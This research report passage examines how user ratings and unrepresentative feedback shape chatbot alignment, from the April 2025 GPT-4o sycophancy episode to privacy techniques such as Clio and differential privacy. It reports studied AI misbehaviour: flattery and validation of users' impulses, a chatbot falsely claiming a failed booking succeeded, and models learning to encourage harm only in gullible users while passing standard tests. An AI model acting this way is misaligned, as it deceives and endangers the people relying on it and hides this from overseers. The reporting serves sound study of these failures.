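When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, they still rated the conversation above average. When they had acted on Claude's judgment or sent messages it had written, often with signs of regret, they rated it well below average. People evidently rate a conversation lower once they recognize the harm, so those who still believe a false claim have no reason to do so.

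This fits the idea that users who trust an AI too much reward its errors, but the study didn't measure trust. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Not everyone enjoys agreement, either. One of the less experienced users whom Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed said it made them uncomfortable that ChatGPT told them what they wanted to hear.

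To test whether a reward model picks up users' apparent taste, the Anthropic-led team wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over someone's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then chose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from didn't make its pick much more or less likely to take over the person's judgment, so it neither strongly favoured such answers nor reliably rejected them. Meta's heart predictor had a related weakness, since Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

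### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

Ratings probably helped to change the behaviour of a widely used model in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that reached all ChatGPT users on April 25 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

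OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. This update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen:

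combined reward = main score + w × predicted approval

Suppose an answer's total score is its main score plus w times its predicted approval. An honest answer has a main score of 1.0 and a predicted approval of 0.3, while a flattering answer has 0.8 and 0.7. Once w rises above 0.5, the flattering answer gets the higher total, even though the honest answer still has the higher main score and no user has changed their mind.

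OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's user trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, so this trial was likely to favour the same behaviour that the new reward had encouraged.

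Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to consider an early testing phase for volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI had admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful.

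The episode is weaker evidence against ratings than it may seem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, listed the ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed, and published no comparison with a model trained without them. It also didn't say which users gave the ratings, so we can't tell whether especially trusting users were responsible.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

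A model trained on ratings might also learn to treat over-trusting people differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the users and rated the replies of a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers repeatedly trained on those ratings with KTO.

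In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a flight or something similar, but its booking tool failed where the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to mark down replies that admitted the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds.

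Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable. They described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, which makes them a fair stand-in for people who trust too much. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

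If the chatbot had to give everyone the same reply, the disapproval of the other 98% would outweigh the approval of the 2%. But it can use clues in the conversation to adapt its replies and please both groups. Persuading more wary people to rate might therefore do little to help over-trusting people, because the model would mainly learn from those ratings how to answer other wary people.

The remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, but this had little effect on the therapy chatbot. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful examples before training stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking instead. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed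 the problem.

The users were simulated, and they rewarded bad advice more predictably than real people would. The chatbot also saw a short description of each user, which could include an explicit label that the person was gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that label. They found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, still small by current standards.

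Later research supports parts of this account. The Claude study found real users approving of conversations that might harm them, but it didn't show that training on their ratings had taught Claude to single out such users. Another weakness is that a preference label records which answer someone chose but not why. To study this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose better answers to certain prompts tended to mention "AI". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, chose answers for their quality, and a survey of people found the same pattern of choices. Training on the choices raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. When the researchers made answers with and without the word equally good, the bias didn't grow.

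Flattery could spread in the same way. If a model's most useful answers were also its most flattering, training could increase the flattery even if every rater disliked it. This is an inference, since Hahm's team didn't test flattery or use ratings from a real product.

### Giving ratings less weight

A developer could give ratings less weight, since they are only one signal among many. Meta's experiment with hearts is the most direct test of this. Han and colleagues released three versions of a model to real users, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

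| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Part of it came from the models learning to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart as they sign off. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The heart predictor tended to penalize justified refusals too, so a separate safety reward had to offset that penalty.

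Lowering the weight clearly reduced the damage, but it reduced the benefit too. The researchers considered the middle version a healthy balance.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta report, describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the last version in April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried five user signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes. It used these to select training examples, and calls their use in reinforcement learning an open question.

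Relying on annotators didn't remove the danger of optimizing too hard for the reward model's scores. The reward model scored the twelfth version above the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations, yet people who used it engaged about 3% less deeply. Nie and colleagues now treat a figure above 65% as a warning. Meta aimed throughout to increase engagement, so its careful use of thumbs ratings doesn't mean it designed the product to resist over-reliance.

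Some researchers want to use more kinds of user behaviour instead of discounting it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several behaviours over different periods, so that a developer can detect and penalize a model that games one of them. For example, the developer could spot a model that received more hearts but drove people away the following week.

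OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say how much weight they currently give to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the weight is small, a company loses little when wary users stop rating answers, and very trusting users have less power to reward flattery. But the company also learns less from users who followed a model's advice and know that it failed.

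## Which groups are missing from the data

Developers don't appear to publish how much their users or reviewers trust them, so outsiders trying to learn whose judgments are missing have to start with recorded traits, mainly sex, age, education and country. Some groups are badly underrepresented, but distrust doesn't seem to be the main cause of most of the gaps.

### The people paid to judge

The labelers who trained InstructGPT in 2022 are still among the best-described paid reviewers. OpenAI hired about 40 of them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and 19 answered a voluntary survey. Of those 19, roughly three-quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

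OpenAI also screened applicants, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. This may have narrowed the range of opinion more than age or nationality did, since applicants of any background had to judge much as OpenAI's researchers did. Distrust had no visible effect on who took part. Older people were probably missing because OpenAI needed few reviewers and recruited them where freelancers look for work.

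In the same year, Anthropic released a widely used set of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, it came from 115 people and is entirely in English. They made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's habits could affect the data noticeably. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened, because the released data don't show which comparisons came from the same reviewer.

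Reviewer pools seem to have grown since then, but outsiders know less about them. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for Project Lily, and Anthropic recruits through data work platforms, yet neither appears to publish its reviewers' ages, education or nationalities. Pay rates hint at who companies want to recruit. The Meta-led team behind Community Alignment, a public set of preference data, paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on the reviewer's country and education. A company that pays extra for qualifications presumably wants graduates. Hiring them helps with questions about tax law, but not with learning what people who left school at 16 want from a chatbot.

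### Who uses ChatGPT and Claude

The gender mix of ChatGPT's users has changed quickly. In early 2023 about 80% of weekly users had male first names, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the share with typically feminine names at 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. Feminine names were still in the majority when OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* appeared in June 2026. Women's lead was largest in countries such as Brazil and Poland, but men dominated in others, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. OpenAI doesn't ask users their sex, so these figures leave out anyone whose first name doesn't clearly suggest one.

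Young people send a disproportionate share of messages. Among users who gave their age, adults aged 25 or under sent nearly half of the messages in OpenAI's 2025 study, Quartz reported. Under-35s still sent the most in early 2026, but older users were catching up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). By August, over-35s had increased their share in almost every country over the previous year, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Message counts matter more than user numbers because a student who asks twenty questions a day leaves far more to train on than a 60-year-old who asks one a week.

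More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mostly in a language other than English. Use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, but OpenAI measures that growth relative to each region's starting point. A country that goes from 10,000 users to 100,000 has grown tenfold but may still supply very little data.

Claude's users are concentrated in richer countries. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Anthropic's *Economic Index* gives Singapore 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while the full *Anthropic Economic Index report* gives Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that India was nevertheless among the five countries with the most total Claude use, because so many people live there.

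Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use had risen from 45% to 48%, whereas OpenAI describes the gap between countries as closing for ChatGPT. Within the United States, Anthropic's report found that use had become more even, with the ten leading states' share falling from 40% to 38%.

The usage statistics that OpenAI regularly publishes through its Signals project exclude people who have opted out of training and users who say they are under 18, according to OpenAI's account of the project (2026). The published shares therefore come close to describing the adults whose chats OpenAI may train on, but they can't show who opted out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) already breaks down conversation topics by age group and type of first name. If OpenAI also published the age and country of opted-out users, outsiders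 could see which groups were leaving the training data without anyone reading a chat.

### Whose conversations are public

Academic researchers can't use the companies' logs, so many rely on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which each draw on roughly 200,000 internet addresses. WildChat's users found its free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. LMSYS-Chat-1M's users came to Chatbot Arena or a demonstration of the Vicuna model, and the LMSYS-Chat-1M paper acknowledges that most were hobbyists and researchers.

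*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes these users as narrow communities that mostly bring coding and other practical tasks. Few people would go to a developers' website for advice about a custody dispute. How people found the sites probably shaped the data more than whether they trusted them.

WildChat also shows that offering access can bring in people whom other datasets miss. About 30% of its users connected from Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. These people are largely missing from OpenAI's own logs, but WildChat includes many of them because it gave them a way to use OpenAI's models. Someone who treated WildChat as a sample of ChatGPT's users would overestimate how many live in these places.

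### Datasets designed to include more people

PRISM, whose ratings several of the earlier experiments used, was an attempt to widen the range of people who give feedback. In late 2023 its researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the survey site Prolific and paid them £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes. Participants first described their values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then held conversations on subjects of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface hid the underlying score of 1 to 100 so people wouldn't anchor on a number.

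The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States, about 300 participants each, matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers set up separate studies in 33 other countries to keep the busiest groups of Prolific workers from dominating. Even so, the full sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

Community Alignment is larger and much less English. The table compares it with PRISM and Anthropic's 2022 data.

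| | Anthropic's 2022 data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Conversations from a typical person | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| People in samples balanced by age, sex and ethnicity | None | 473, in two countries | 2,215, in five countries |

PRISM recruited roughly 600 people for its British and American samples, but the final samples contain 473, presumably because the researchers later found that the original ones didn't quite match recent census figures and partly corrected the mismatch. Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, so it includes nobody from Africa or East Asia.

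PRISM found modest differences in what groups talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. After controlling for whether participants had been asked to discuss something controversial, 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But most small clusters of similar questions came from a mixture of people. For example, a cluster of questions about whether God exists had equal numbers of religious and irreligious participants.

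Groups also preferred different models. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is noise, because random panels of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. Some may also reflect people in different places asking different questions.

When panels chose one model for everyone, panels of White Americans seemed to pick models that suited the whole population slightly better than those picked by representative panels, but their choices left non-White people worse off.

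### Trust, access and recruitment

Distrust doesn't seem to be the main thing keeping people out of the data, because the countries that trust AI most seem to supply less data per person. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Yet Claude use per person is far lower in India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which are emerging economies, than in Canada.

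Income explains part of this pattern. Anthropic found that a country with 1% more income per person tends to use Claude about 0.7% more per working-age person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. Rich countries tend to have better internet connections and more office work, and a subscription costs their residents a smaller share of their pay. This is a correlation between countries, so it can't separate the effect of income from the effects of language or the kinds of jobs people do.

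Distrust could still reduce use within every country. Suppose 40% of people in a rich country trust AI, and 60% of them use a chatbot, as do 40% of wary people. Overall use is 48%. In a poorer country, 60% trust AI, but only 20% of them and 10% of wary people use a chatbot, so overall use is 16%. Trusting people are more likely to use chatbots in both countries, yet the less trusting country has three times the share of users. We can therefore learn little from the international figures about how many wary Canadians are missing from Claude's logs. The survey also measured trust in AI in general, not whether people trusted a particular company with their data.

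The speed at which ChatGPT's sex gap closed also suggests that distrust was a minor cause of it. Women went from about a fifth of users to more than half in under three years, which a stable difference in trust between men and women can't easily explain. OpenAI attributes the change to ChatGPT's shift from a specialist's tool to an everyday one. Women's trust may have risen over the same period, but the usage figures don't measure trust.

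Women may share less with a chatbot than men do, even if many of its users are women. Malki and colleagues found that women in their UK survey were less willing than men to share basic facts, such as their age, or their sexual orientation, banking details, budget or photos. For basic facts, women's odds of being at all willing were about 80% lower, which would reduce a 97% chance to 87%. However, women were not significantly less willing to share their medical history or significantly more worried about privacy.

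Comfort followed a similar pattern in the Swiss experiment on surveillance news. On a five-point scale of comfort with voicing opinions online, women scored 0.36 points lower than men, about twice the effect of reading a surveillance article. People with a degree or similar qualification scored 0.18 points higher. But Festic and colleagues found no clear gaps by sex, age or education in willingness to answer personal questions.

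These gaps might have little to do with surveillance. A woman may keep her opinions offline because strangers have insulted her for them, regardless of who stores the data. The articles also did not clearly affect women, older people or the less educated more than others, although one set of tests for these differences produced no usable estimates for searching and personal questions.

Education seems to affect the data in two ways. In the UK survey, people whose education ended at secondary school were less willing to share health information than those with a bachelor's degree. If someone with a bachelor's degree had an 85% chance of being at all willing, the difference in odds would put the chance for someone with only a secondary education at about 62%. People with more than a bachelor's degree were more likely to have opted out of training, as were people aged 35–44, those who used chatbots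 for work and those who used more than one chatbot.

Wary people with less education may therefore tend to leave things out, while those with more education switch off training and keep typing.

There is very little evidence on opting out, because only 15 people in the survey had done it. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten such cases for each factor in the analysis, and Malki and colleagues included many more factors than that would allow. Using several chatbots may raise the odds of opting out, for example, but their estimate that it multiplies those odds by 18 is close to meaningless.

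Distrust probably explains even less of the gaps among paid reviewers, because this work requires the right language, a suitable computer and an account on a platform that operates in the reviewer's country. Some people may refuse the work because they distrust AI companies, but nobody appears to have counted them. Comparable figures on trust in chatbot companies by ethnicity are also hard to find.

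### What consent did to medical records

Medical researchers, unlike chatbot companies, have measured how people who let others use their records differ from people who don't. Researchers can sometimes compare the two groups because hospitals keep records on patients whether or not they agree to research.

Michelle Kho, Mark Duffett and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for consent to use their medical records in *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (2009). Of 161,604 eligible patients, about 67% agreed. Those who agreed often differed from the rest in age, sex, race, education, income or health, but not in a consistent direction. Older patients, for example, were more willing in some studies and less willing in others. A chatbot company therefore can't use these findings to correct for bias in its own data, or safely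 assume that a bias it finds in one country will appear in another.

Who is missing also depends on whether people have to opt in or opt out. Yvonne de Man and colleagues' 2023 review of 15 studies found an average consent rate of 84% when patients had to opt in. In the one study that tried both methods, only 21% opted in, but about 96% stayed in when they had to opt out. The people who opted in were more likely to be men and tended to have more education and higher incomes. Most large chatbot companies train on users' chats by default, so their data should have less of this bias than data from volunteers.

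A Canadian stroke registry shows how large the error can be. In a 2004 paper, Jack Tu and colleagues reported that requiring written consent left the registry with only 39% of eligible patients in its first phase and 51% in its second. About 7% of enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 22% of those not enrolled. The death rate among all eligible patients must have been around 14–16%, so a doctor who relied on the enrolled patients alone would have underestimated it by more than half.

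Many of the patients missing from the registry had died or gone home before a nurse could ask for their consent, and most had not refused. The registry was missing its sickest patients because they were hard to reach. A chatbot company may similarly lack conversations from people in a crisis who have no time to type. A more reassuring consent request would have done little to fill either gap.

### Whose opinions the models reflect

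Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues carried out the best-known test of whether these gaps reach the model. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), they gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They then compared each model's answers with those of 60 groups, such as people over 65 or Catholics:

alignment on a question = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) / (number of options − 1)

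The distance measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale for the two sets to match. Suppose 50% of a group agrees with a statement, 30% is neutral and 20% disagrees, and the model gives those answers 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. To match the model, 20% of the group's answers would have to move one step, from neutral to agree, and another 10% would have to move two steps, from disagree to agree. The distance is (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × 2), or 0.4. With three options, the alignment is 1 − 0.4/2, or 0.8.

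Models with only pre-training gave opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave opinions closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups whose views the models reflected poorly.

Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that this shift fits what OpenAI had published about InstructGPT's young, educated labelers. But freelancers in Bangladesh and the Philippines are not wealthy American liberals, so the labelers' own opinions can't explain the whole shift. OpenAI's instructions, or its preference for applicants who agreed with its researchers, may have mattered as much. Ali and colleagues provide firmer evidence that reviewers can change a model. They retrained models on one group's ratings at a time and found moderate differences.

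Newer models still favour some values over others. Community Alignment surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, with samples matched to each country's population. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Some answers leaned towards tradition and religion or towards secular reasoning, and others towards economic and physical security or towards personal freedom. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular reasoning and personal freedom, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

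That figure depends on some debatable choices. The main analysis left out every case where someone preferred the ordinary answer from a Llama model, which may make people and models look further apart than they are. GPT-4o judged the models' answers, and its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time.

The result also doesn't show that missing people caused the lean. Telling a model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The models could evidently express traditional views but seldom did so without that instruction. Training on feedback from a narrow group could produce this pattern, but so could a developer's own rules.

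Some studies test instead whether a model treats groups differently. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed real PRISM conversations before factual questions unrelated to the user's identity. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered slightly under half of the medical questions differently for Black and White users, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Llama 3 and the Chinese model Qwen3 also suggested lower salaries for non-White applicants than for equally qualified White applicants.

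Kearney and colleagues attribute this to clues in how people write. But PRISM's groups also tended to choose different topics, so the models may have been responding partly to what people discussed. Unequal treatment also doesn't show whose feedback was missing, because a model could learn stereotypes from its pre-training text even if every group rated its answers equally often.

Current political tests make it harder to tell whose opinions a model reflects, because chatbots adapt to the person asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites one study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire. In another study it cites, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

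Timoneda's experiment used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking about a topic. On abortion, OpenAI's system tended to agree with whoever was asking, while Google's Gemma refused to take a side. Claude gave strongly conservative users an answer 35% of the time, without adopting their views, and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position for everyone.

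A system that agrees with each user has no single set of opinions to compare with the public's. Developers also write rules about how their systems should handle politics, and they disclose only part of the process. An outsider who finds a political lean therefore usually can't tell whether it came from the reviewers, the users or those rules. For example, between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, Grok stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but continued to accommodate conservatives. The experiment doesn't show why, but a developer could cause such a change by rewriting the system's instructions, even if the same people supplied the feedback.

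## Whether protections, paid panels or AI feedback can fill the gap

A developer that suspects wary people are missing from its data can try to win them back with promises or with technology that limits what it can learn about them. It can also pay other people to judge answers or have AI models do it.

### When a promise reassures and when it alarms

Telling people that their data are safe is easy and could affect all four of a user's decisions: whether to use a chatbot, what to disclose, whether to allow training and whether to rate answers. Few experiments have tested such promises with chatbots, but survey researchers have tested them for decades because they also rely on strangers to disclose sensitive information.

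*Confidentiality Assurances and Response*, a 1995 review of these experiments by Eleanor Singer, Dawn Von Thurn and Esther Miller, found that promising confidentiality made people slightly more likely to answer sensitive questions but made no clear difference to harmless ones. But Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz had earlier found that people who read an elaborate assurance expected more intrusive questions and were less willing to take part.

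Even good news about privacy can make people cautious. In *Now That You Mention It* (2017), Helia Marreiros and colleagues found that participants shown favourable information about how companies treat personal data disclosed less identifying and sensitive information than those who had read nothing about privacy. The researchers' explanation is that most people don't think about privacy until someone brings it up.

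People can also open up for reasons that have little to do with whether it is safe to do so. Leslie John, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found that people admitted to more misbehaviour on a website that looked frivolous and unprofessional than on one that looked like an official university survey. A chatbot's friendly tone may similarly encourage more candor than its privacy policy does.

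The text about encryption in the Kazakh experiment hardly changed how many people refused to answer. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* suggests that threats affect people more than reassurance does, and that the promise of encryption wasn't credible in a country whose government has intercepted encrypted traffic. Karpa concludes that reassurance doesn't undo the effect of surveillance. But nobody read both the reminder about surveillance and the text about encryption, so the experiment can't show whether the promise would have reassured people who had just read the reminder.

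Specific safeguards made little difference to how American ChatGPT users judged imaginary cases of data sharing. Tran and colleagues found that removing personal details raised the appropriateness rating by about 2 points out of 100, and anonymizing the chats raised it by 1.4. Even with prior consent and both safeguards, sharing all of someone's chats with an American hospital to improve people's experience of AI would score only about 41.

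Participants with strong privacy concerns didn't respond more to consent than others did. If reassurance mostly won over people who were already comfortable, it would make selection bias worse.

### Summarizing chats without reading them

A company can also learn from conversations without showing them to its staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A model notes the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar notes and discards any group with too few people or conversations. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and analysts see only those that pass a final check for private information.

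To test Clio, the researchers gave it 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio's results can shape alignment training even though nobody trains on the chats. Willison, in *Clio*, quotes Anthropic staff saying they look for harmless topics on which Claude refuses too often. They hire people to write training examples on those topics and also generate synthetic ones. At that time Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default, so users had some influence over Claude without their words becoming training text.

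The method therefore reduces the harm done when users refuse permission to train, but it can't capture questions people never type, and it deliberately leaves out small groups. According to Willison, the goal was for every group to represent at least 1,000 users. If 800 people asked about a rare illness, their questions would be dropped from the results or merged into a broader group, such as general medical advice. A list of topics also doesn't show which of two answers those people would have preferred.

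Anthropic (2026) reported in August on a pilot in which three outside research teams used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, and Claude answered them. If a question was badly worded, Claude could sort conversations into misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The teams tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

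Anthropic drew the coding sessions only from users who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for users who refused.

Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's safeguards as layers of defence and acknowledge that they carry no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that such safeguards can fail and reveal private details from invented medical chats. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and described further protections it was exploring. It also says that outside auditors who tested the pilot's data could not identify any users.

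### Conversations the company cannot read

Companies have long encrypted chats in storage and in transit. But that protection normally ends when a model processes the text, because the text then sits unencrypted in the computer's memory (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Confidential computing processes the text inside a sealed part of the hardware that the operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. Before sending anything, the user's device can check that the sealed system is running the expected software.

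Apple built a system of this kind, called Private Cloud Compute, for some requests to Apple Intelligence. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) announced Google's version, which runs Gemini models for features such as transcript summaries on Pixel phones, and promised that not even Google could see the data. In May 2026, Meta applied the same approach to ordinary chatbot conversations with Incognito Chat. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*, Meta's servers don't save these conversations, so users can't reopen them later. The Canadian company Cohere followed in September with a version for businesses, and plans to publish the software so that auditors can check its claims.

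If people believe these promises, they may start using a chatbot or tell it more. But a company that can't read a conversation can't train on it in the usual way. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) lists limits on training, the chatbot's memory and human moderation among the consequences of Meta's design.

Sealed chats could even make the remaining logs less representative. Suppose people bring 60 painful problems a day to an ordinary chatbot. With a sealed mode available, they bring 90, 50 of them to the sealed mode. More people get help, but the developer has 40 such conversations to learn from, a third fewer than before. Published data on how people divide their conversations between the two modes is hard to find.

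Federated training is meant to let developers learn from people's text while keeping it private. The developer sends the current model to a sample of devices. Each device trains the model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the developer averages. Google has used this method for word predictions on its phone keyboard. A chatbot company could in theory learn from ratings this way without collecting the conversations, though its largest models are far too big to train on a phone. The returned changes can reveal something about the text behind them, so developers often add random noise.

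### Hiding one person in the noise

Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much noise is enough. It limits how far one person's data can change the probability of any result:

probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them

A larger ε (epsilon) means weaker protection. When ε is 0, one person's data make no difference. When ε is 1, they can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely, and when ε is 16, almost 9 million times as likely. They can also make a result less likely, by at most the same factor. Many systems use a slightly looser version that allows the limit to fail with a tiny probability, δ (delta).

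Suppose a chatbot asks which of two answers a user prefers, and the user's phone sometimes reports the opposite. To achieve an ε of 1, the phone has to tell the truth e/(1 + e) of the time, or about 73%. Nobody can be sure what any one person chose, but the company can still estimate the overall share:

true share = (reported share − 0.27) / 0.46

If 52% of people prefer answer A, about 50.9% of the reports will be for A, and the formula recovers the 52%. However, when opinion is nearly even, the company needs about 4.7 times as many reports to match the precision of ordinary ones, and about 17 times as many if ε is 0.5. A popular chatbot can easily collect that many on a common question, but 4,000 reports from a small group would give an estimate only about as precise as 850 ordinary ones would.

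Apple uses noisy reports from devices to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. Apple can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it, so by design it never learns of rare requests. For longer text, Apple writes synthetic emails and sends numerical descriptions of them to a small number of devices. Each device reports, with noise, which description is closest to its owner's recent emails. Apple can then test or train its models on synthetic emails that resemble real ones, without collecting anyone's mail. Only people who have opted in to sharing device analytics take part, and adding noise to their reports protects them without making them representative.

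*Urania* (2025) describes Google's counterpart to Clio, which has this kind of guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026) applied the system to conversations about creating and editing images with Gemini, including pictures of users and their families. In earlier tests, evaluators preferred the system's summaries to summaries made without the privacy guarantee, so the noise doesn't necessarily make summaries of common topics less useful.

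A mathematical privacy guarantee has a less clear effect on what users do. In a 2021 study of over 2,000 people, Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles found that people were more willing to share when they thought the leaks that differential privacy prevents were less likely. But the descriptions companies used set those expectations haphazardly. A user could easily think the company never sees their data, though many systems collect the original text and add noise only later. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a company from inferring things about one person from what similar people share.

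### Why noise costs small groups more

The usual way to train a large model with differential privacy is to limit how much each example can change the model's weights, then add random noise to the combined change. The model still learns well from common examples because thousands of them change the weights in the same direction. It learns less well from unusual examples because they tend to produce larger changes, which the limit reduces, and there are too few of them to outweigh the noise.

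Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. A model trained the ordinary way still recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With differential privacy (an ε of about 6), the model recognized 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. Capping each example's changes to the model without adding noise gave 93% for the 8s, so most of the loss came from combining capping with noise.

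The same pattern appeared for darker-skinned faces in a set of mostly lighter-skinned ones, and for tweets in African-American English. In a federated experiment with 80,000 Reddit users, the private model was biased towards very common words, which made it less accurate for people with moderately large vocabularies.

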